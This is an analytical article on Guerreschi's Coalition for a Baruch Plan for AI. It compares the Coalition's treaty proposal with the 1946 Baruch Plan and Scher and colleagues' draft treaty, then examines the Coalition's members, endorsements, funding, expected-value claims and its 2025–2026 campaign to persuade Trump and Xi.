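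The veto matters more, because Guerreschi argues for an assembly that decides by majority on the grounds that the veto caused the plan's failure. But the plan did win a majority, with ten of twelve members in favour. That is 83 per cent, well above the 65 per cent of states that he wanted for ratifying his own charter.

If the Commission's vote had been final, the Authority would have begun work without the Soviet Union, which would have kept inspectors out and could still have tested a bomb in August 1949, as it did. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly argue that the veto Baruch fought over probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, with or without a vote.

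Guerreschi's claim that the unthinkable became US policy within a year of Hiroshima is better supported. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that governments may adopt radical proposals when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. But Guerreschi goes further and says the plan owed less to Hiroshima than to the foresight of scientists. If he is right, governments might act on AI without waiting for a catastrophe.

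His evidence for this is partly wrong. He says that by 1951 both countries were making bombs 3,000 times as destructive as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, with a yield about 700 times Hiroshima's, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. Scientists' support did help the Acheson-Lilienthal Report get a hearing, but Zaidi and Dafoe list it as only one of four conditions that did so. The others were widespread fear of the bomb, the experience of a terrible war, and the fact that governments were already building new international institutions. Some scientists are worried about AI too, but it has not destroyed a city as the bomb had.

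### How AI differs from uranium

Baruch called tight control of raw materials the keystone of his plan. The nearest equivalent for AI is control of advanced chips, which are expensive and come from a small number of factories. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is fairly optimistic about treaties that limit very large training runs because, with the right preparation, most of the foreseeable problems would be ones that nuclear inspectors have already overcome. Governments would first need an affordable way to check chips without exposing secrets. The paper also notes that intelligence agencies missed Iraq's secret nuclear facilities, which disproved the assumption that they would reliably find such sites.

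Other differences make AI harder to control. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI and that it is already used throughout the economy, so restrictions would disrupt much more than nuclear controls did. They also think the danger of AI accidents is harder to grasp than the danger of a bomb.

Once a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little strategic value. The most worrying difference on Zaidi and Dafoe's list is that they see no such limit for AI, so a state might always gain by getting further ahead, or fear that its rival would. They thought in 2021 that two other differences made AI easier to control: the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and their interests were less directly opposed.

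Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it doesn't hold, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, takes the plan's failure as evidence of how strongly states resist giving up sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited measures may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. In 1957, governments agreed on a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

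Guerreschi has a reasonable answer to this advice, which is that there isn't time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 22 years after Baruch's speech. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, it became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can't rely on a process that slow, but urgency doesn't make the bolder treaty easier to agree on.

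### The Coalition's members

Guerreschi announced the Coalition in July 2024 as an open group of NGOs that states would later join. By the time he formally launched it on 18 December, it had a 90-page case for the treaty and an open call for supporters. It began with six organisations, grew to ten, and is now a registered Italian nonprofit.

In his 2026 appeal to donors, Guerreschi names five of the ten:

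- the AI working group of the World Federalist Movement, which dates from 1947
- PauseAI, a protest and lobbying group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI
- AITreaty.org, which gathered hundreds of experts' signatures for a treaty and has been drafting one
- the International Congress for the Governance of AI
- the European Center for Peace and Development, which is linked to the UN's University for Peace

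The Trustless Computing Association, which convened the group, makes six. Neither this appeal nor the Association's list of partners names the other four.

"Ten international NGOs" is a generous description. The Trustless Computing Association describes AITreaty.org as an initiative that hoped to become an NGO, and the Congress as dormant. The Congress's founder, the ethicist Wendell Wallach, also sits on the Association's board. PauseAI is the clearest example of an active outside group, and it confirmed its membership itself. *CBPAI*, PauseAI's message to its supporters, described the goal as a treaty and an organisation, and asked for volunteers because most of the Coalition's website and social media still had to be set up.

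Members do not seem to have committed to much. The predecessor coalition asked them only to agree with its text and promote it as far as they could, and PauseAI's message mentions no further duty. But an early funding application lists about 1,800 volunteer hours, including 750 from Guerreschi, 130 from PauseAI's leader Joep Meindertsma and 80 from Wallach.

### The endorsements he cites

In his appeal, Guerreschi also lists five prominent people outside the Coalition who he says have independently called for or endorsed the Baruch Plan as a model for AI, but the list is weaker evidence of support than it appears.

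Guerreschi quotes Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited AI scientist, as calling the Baruch Plan "an important avenue to explore to avoid a globally catastrophic outcome" in a July 2024 podcast. The words appear to come from Bengio's essay of the same month, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where they refer to international treaties in general. The essay mentions the Baruch Plan as an interesting case that may help explain why treaties sometimes fail. Bengio supports trying for a treaty, but that does not amount to endorsing one modelled on the Baruch Plan.

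Guerreschi's source for Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a May 2023 report in The Economist, and his source for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is a podcast from that December. He quotes neither man, so readers can't tell whether Clark and Tallinn wanted an authority that would own dangerous AI or just mentioned the plan as a precedent. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI acknowledges in *The ASI Race* (2026) that its first money came from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, so Tallinn is not disinterested. Guerreschi says only that the other two, Ian Hogarth of the UK's AI Safety Institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "referenced" the model.

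### The treaty the Coalition wants

At its launch, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI still wanted the three bodies from Guerreschi's first plan: a safety agency, the Global Lab and the IT Security Agency. In January 2025 he called for "geopolitical realism", by which he meant giving the United States, China and other powerful states more say in the drafting and a larger share of AI's benefits. By 2026 he wanted Trump and Xi to lead the treaty together. The treaty's terms are still undecided, and the Coalition began private consultations on them after a first roundtable in Washington in September 2026.

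A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence everywhere could itself become a tool of oppression, a danger Guerreschi takes seriously. Version 2.6 of the Coalition's Strategic Memo devotes pages 124 to 136 to enforcement mechanisms meant to prevent both superintelligence and authoritarianism. In his public summary, he says the "inherent dynamics" of such a treaty and deliberate choices about how states negotiate it make success on both counts likely or highly likely.

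He does not explain those dynamics in the summary, and the obvious ones would have the opposite effect. Inspectors who could find a hidden data centre in any country would have great power, and the two governments leading the treaty would have the most influence over them. Baruch's predecessors proposed a concrete safeguard, spreading plants across countries. Guerreschi's old rules for server rooms, which split encryption keys among three countries, follow the same principle and are more specific than anything in the summary.

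The table compares Baruch's plan and the Coalition's plan with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| | Baruch Plan (1946) | The Coalition | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | US proposal, run by an international authority | United States and China together | United States and China, on an Executive Council that others may join |
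| Prohibitions | Dangerous nuclear work by anyone except the Authority | Superintelligence and grave misuse | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
| Voting | No veto over punishment | Weighted majority in an assembly as of early 2025; no published rule for a US-China-led treaty | As few states as possible needed to change the terms |
| Enforcement | Ownership, inspection and punishment | Global safety and IT security agencies | Tracking of chips, sanctions, and disruption of forbidden projects if necessary |
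| Shared development | The Authority leads atomic research | The Global Lab | None |

Scher and colleagues are much more exact about what they would forbid. They would limit a training run to 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present race creates more.

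The two proposals differ most over shared development. Baruch wanted his Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge because it would otherwise fail to recognise misuse, and the same argument supports Guerreschi's Global Lab. Scher and colleagues reject joint development because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, whoever builds it. Their inspectors would therefore have to recognise dangerous research without doing it themselves. Guerreschi's lab could recognise it more easily, but only by doing research close to what the treaty is supposed to prohibit.

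Guerreschi's proposal and that of Scher and colleagues have moved closer on voting. Neither treaty could work without both the United States and China, so each gives the two countries a veto in practice. Scher and colleagues accept this openly, and they are probably right to, since a ten-to-nothing vote in 1946 did not bring the Baruch Plan into force. Guerreschi has returned to the veto that he blamed for that plan's failure, while still promising donors "a more effective treaty-making model".

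He may also be repeating the unfairness that Boudreaux and colleagues found in the Baruch Plan. He tells Americans that the treaty would secure US economic leadership and prevent Chinese dominance. Beijing could see a treaty advertised in those terms much as Moscow saw Baruch's.

The UN's process for AI is far more modest. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel may not prescribe policy, and neither body can ban, inspect or punish anything. The Assembly also limited both to non-military uses of AI, whereas in 1946 it asked its Atomic Energy Commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons.

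## Persuading Trump and Xi, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Guerreschi stopped trying to start with smaller states and set out to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Donald Trump to lead a treaty with Xi Jinping. Guerreschi calls this treaty "The Deal of the Century". In the winter of 2024–25 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI had already planned to approach Xi, president-elect Trump and their advisers while it recruited other states. By September 2025 it was asking donors to fund work aimed only at Trump's circle.

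### Why Trump

Guerreschi argues that the United States and China would have to lead any treaty that both must sign, because Xi probably wouldn't accept a treaty led by others and Trump certainly wouldn't. Xi has called for global AI governance since 2023, which leaves Trump as the obstacle. In 2025 Guerreschi thought three or four of the right people could persuade Trump if they acted together, and that Xi would then follow.

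The claim about Xi is the weak step in the argument. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, lists many encouraging statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But calling for governance falls well short of offering to stop, and Xi has also told his country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, as Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out.

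Chinese specialists disagree about how much China and the United States could do together on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises what several of them published around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. That objection applies to any deal between two presidents, and it is closer to Guerreschi's 2023 plan than to his current one. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, took a view more like Guerreschi's current one, arguing that only China and the United States have the resources and convening power to bring other countries along. These views are not official policy. No US president has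 offered Xi a ban on superintelligence, so nobody knows whether he would accept one.

### The memo and the October tour

The Strategic Memo began as a 70-page analysis and had grown to 356 pages by 30 December 2025. It profiles at least 14 "influencers", the Coalition's word for people who might change Trump's mind. They include Vice President JD Vance, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the heads of several AI companies and Pope Leo XIV. Each profile covers the person's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and suggests arguments based on these. The pitch to Trump himself is that he was born on the day of Baruch's speech and could secure his legacy by finishing what Truman started.

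Guerreschi says the profiles draw on hundreds of articles and videos (517 in one account, 667 in another). He concludes that most of these people hold deep humanist values and are privately uncomfortable with the race to superintelligence. But public statements are poor evidence of private feelings, and several of these people run companies in the race. Even a worried adviser might not want to use up influence with Trump on a treaty.

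In October 2025 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI campaigned in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington. It had expected 15 to 20 contacts and reported more than 85, at a cost of about $180 for each "high-value" meeting. It said the contacts included 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it also reported 18 "engagements" with the national security establishment. The Coalition also handed letters to staff at the three companies' offices.

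People at the leading AI companies were willing to talk to Guerreschi, but commitments were harder to get. The Coalition wanted three or four influencers to agree to approach Trump together before his first summit with Xi, then expected in April 2026, and it has not reported that any agreed. After the tour, it claimed to have contacts who could introduce it to two of its ten main targets. By autumn 2026 it claimed "working channels" to four of twelve, but it does not name the four or say what any of them has agreed to do. Its later updates to donors do not mention a second tour that was planned for early 2026.

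### Letters, the Vatican and the Washington roundtable

On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump's visit to China began, the Coalition published an open letter telling him that the AI deal of the century was his to strike. The Coalition says it "routed" the letter to him, but doesn't say through whom, or whether he or his staff read it.

Guerreschi, who is partly based in Rome, also hoped to enlist the Vatican. In March 2026 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI drafted a programme for a symposium there, tentatively on 18 June, about whether the Church could help lead the way to a global treaty. The partner organisation was still "to be confirmed", and the Coalition did not report in its later updates that the event took place. When the Pope presented his encyclical on AI in May alongside a co-founder of Anthropic, the Coalition published an analysis of what the Vatican and Anthropic might achieve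 together.

Neither the Pope nor Vance is an easy route to Trump. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had called the Pope "WEAK on Crime" and "terrible for Foreign Policy" that spring. Vance, a Catholic convert, might listen to the Vatican, but the same article argues that an American pope at odds with Trump is a bigger problem for Vance than for anyone else in the president's circle.

In June, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company responded by withdrawing one from the public, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Chinese state television also attacked Anthropic in a post setting out principles for AI talks with Washington, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

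The Coalition held its first Washington roundtable in September 2026. It had hoped to frame the event so that the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office would send someone, but it has not said who came. It turned the roundtables into private Consultations on what a treaty led by the United States and China should contain, a change it says was based "on what we learned". Private talks may suit officials who could not be seen at a public event, but outsiders cannot tell who is taking part.

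### Funding

The Coalition has done all this on very little money. Its page on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, lists $70,000: $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in February 2025 and $10,000 from Ryan Kidd that October. Kidd promised to explain his grant the next day, but a year later Guerreschi was still asking him for the explanation.

The total does not include a $45,000 grant from the same fund, which Guerreschi announced on the same page in mid-2026. He may not have received the money yet when he updated the total. With the grant, the Coalition would have raised $115,000.

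The Coalition has no office and spends about $7,500 a month on a full-time director and a part-time chief operating officer. At that rate, $70,000 would last nine months and $115,000 about fifteen. About 20 months passed between the first grant and the autumn 2026 appeal, so the Coalition must have spent less for part of that time or found money elsewhere. Guerreschi mentions "recurrent and extended funding gaps" and says that fundraising takes up far too much of his time. He is now asking for $30,000 to cover 90 days, and for about $800,000 over 18 months. The larger sum would raise monthly spending roughly sixfold.

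### The expected-value estimate

In 2025 Guerreschi made his case to effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it does the most good. He estimated that the Coalition had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of influencing Trump if it executed the plan properly, and that Trump would then have a 10 to 30 per cent chance of succeeding. He put the overall chance of success at 1 to 3 per cent.

Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.5 per cent, and multiplying the two high ones gives 4.5, so his range for the combined probability is too narrow. This is a small problem, because the midpoints, 10 and 20 per cent, do give 2 per cent. A bigger problem is that he gives no evidence for the inputs. The second has to cover Xi's agreement, a text that would prevent superintelligence, a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and enforcement. If each of those four had an independent 50 per cent chance, the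 second input would be about 6 per cent, below the bottom of his range for it.

He also credits the Coalition with the whole treaty. Trump might pursue one anyway, because of a frightening accident or the advice of someone better connected, so a donor should count only how much the Coalition raises the chance of a treaty.

Guerreschi then compared his plan with "traditional" approaches such as UN negotiations and national regulation. He gave those a 0.1 per cent chance at a cost of $10 million to $100 million, and called their expected value "near zero". But he also wrote that his own plan would beat almost any other even if its chance were only 0.1 per cent. At equal odds, its only advantage would be its budget of $100,000 to $500,000, which was 20 to 1,000 times smaller. That would be a good reason to prefer it, but it doesn't justify treating a 0.1 per cent chance as negligible for the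 other approaches but decisive for his own.

The problem is that Guerreschi puts an "essentially infinite" value on success. Expected value is probability multiplied by value, so any plan with a chance of success above zero has an infinite expected value. Plans with a 2 per cent, 0.1 per cent or one-in-a-billion chance therefore come out equal, and so do the UN negotiations he dismissed. If a plan could also do infinite harm, for example by producing the permanent dictatorship he fears, the calculation sets an infinite loss against an infinite gain and has no answer.

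Very large but finite stakes do allow a comparison. Suppose a treaty would save the eight billion people now alive, and $300,000 bought a one-in-a-million chance of getting it. On average, that would save 8,000 lives at less than $40 each. So a donor could reject Guerreschi's 2 per cent estimate as wildly optimistic and still think the campaign worth funding. But the same reasoning applies to every other inexpensive project with a small chance of preventing extinction, and choosing among them requires some evidence about which is most likely to succeed.

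### How readers responded

Readers of the effective altruists' main forum voted the appeal down to a score of −11, and nobody commented. In January 2025 Guerreschi had introduced the Coalition on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, where his post scored 11 and also drew no comments. A later appeal there, in 2026, started an argument.

One reader thought Trump would most likely keep rejecting treaties and cooperation, as he had in the past. Guerreschi had listed 22 reasons why Trump might be persuaded, including that his low approval ratings meant he needed a dramatic achievement. The reader compared this to betting on a gambler because he is deep in debt and needs to win. The reader also argued that people who want faster AI development pay for Trump's AI policy, so campaigners would do better to help remove Trump from office.

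Guerreschi replied that removal was very unlikely and would make Vance president, which he thought would suit his plan even better. He also said that low ratings make Trump more open to advisers with a good plan, even if his motive is vanity. That is possible, but it doesn't answer the point about the gambler. A president who needs a success can look for one in many places, and a treaty takes years to negotiate.

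Another reader liked the idea and planned to donate, but worried that people from the AI safety world were too odd and too poorly connected to persuade powerful people. Guerreschi answered that he had grown up wealthy, come second in an Italian national golf championship and spent years in Miami Beach society. He also cited his contacts at the Vatican and the results of the October tour. This is better evidence that he can meet powerful people than that he can persuade them. Few people outside these forums seem to have commented on the campaign.

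### Others with the same idea

Guerreschi told donors in 2025 that no organisation was targeting Trump's inner circle on AI, and in 2026 he described the Coalition's work as "a nearly empty niche". Others were already making much the same public appeal. Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025) urged Trump to secure his legacy with an AI deal with China. In *The AI Deal of the Century?* (RealClearWire, July 2025), the researcher Jason Hausenloy proposed a Trump-led deal to stop anyone from building superintelligence, using the same slogan as Guerreschi and a similar appeal to Trump's hopes of a Nobel Peace Prize. Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty that November.

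By 2026 some of the people making such appeals were much closer to Trump. Beall (2026), a former Pentagon official who runs the AI Policy Network, urged him to compete hard with China but seek a narrow framework on AI weapons and runaway AI. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, praised the president's talks with Xi and suggested they might win him the Nobel. More than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the White House to require government reviews of the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Before Xi's visit in September, the same paper ran *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece calling for a Trump–Xi treaty.

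Guerreschi can fairly say that most of these people wanted less than he does, and that publishing an op-ed is different from campaigning privately. The Bannon letter also supports his hunch that people around Trump are worried about AI, but it means that a donor who wants to reach those people has other options, some with better access.

Salvador also cites a poll in which 77 per cent supported a deal with China on stopping terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Guerreschi gives the same percentage for voters who want a strong international AI treaty, but he began using it long before this poll appeared. He gives no source for it in his 2026 appeal, and its origin is unclear.

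### What the two governments did

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Their governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Axios attributed the White House's shift on AI to fear that the technology was advancing faster than governments could control it. Neither account mentions the Coalition, and the Coalition claims no credit for the talks in its updates to donors. Its letter and roundtable were close in time to the two presidents' meetings, but nothing else connects them to the governments'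 actions.

On 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". On the 20th he discussed trade and AI with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, as reported in The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, but made no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

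The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The administration uses the term for AI in general, not specifically for the superintelligence that concerns Guerreschi. Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

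In November Bessent said the two countries also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that when the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

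The LessWrong critic has so far been right to doubt that there would be a treaty, but Trump agreed to more cooperation on AI in 2026 than many people expected. Guerreschi was right that Xi would sound keener than Trump, though Xi hasn't publicly called for a ban on superintelligence either.

### A treaty or a technical exchange

Many analysts think the two governments should aim for something modest. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to share their tests and safeguards without bargaining over them, and say the parties "should not aim at a binding treaty, or even shared norms". They think trust has to come first. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which each government supported for its own reasons. They say a meeting in Geneva that year went badly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese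 sent political and foreign policy officials.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process of at least one to two years rather than a single arms-control treaty. One reason is that China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and the American system is incomplete. The Center for American Progress was more ambitious before the September talks and wanted the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development. This was partly because more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for international efforts to do so, a call that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. Even so, the Center told readers not to expect a treaty.

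Guerreschi would object, correctly, that sharing test methods does not stop anyone from building superintelligence. MacCarthy and Schonander's first list of risks covers hacking, weapons and unreliable software, but not superintelligence. Whether the slower approach is a mistake depends mostly on how much time is left, and Guerreschi's deadlines have moved. In 2025 he told donors that the race might become unstoppable in about 12 months. In 2026 he described a "critical" window that lasts through 2027. If there is more time than he fears, the modest talks could help his cause, because a treaty would need officials in both countries who already agree on how to recognise a dangerous system.
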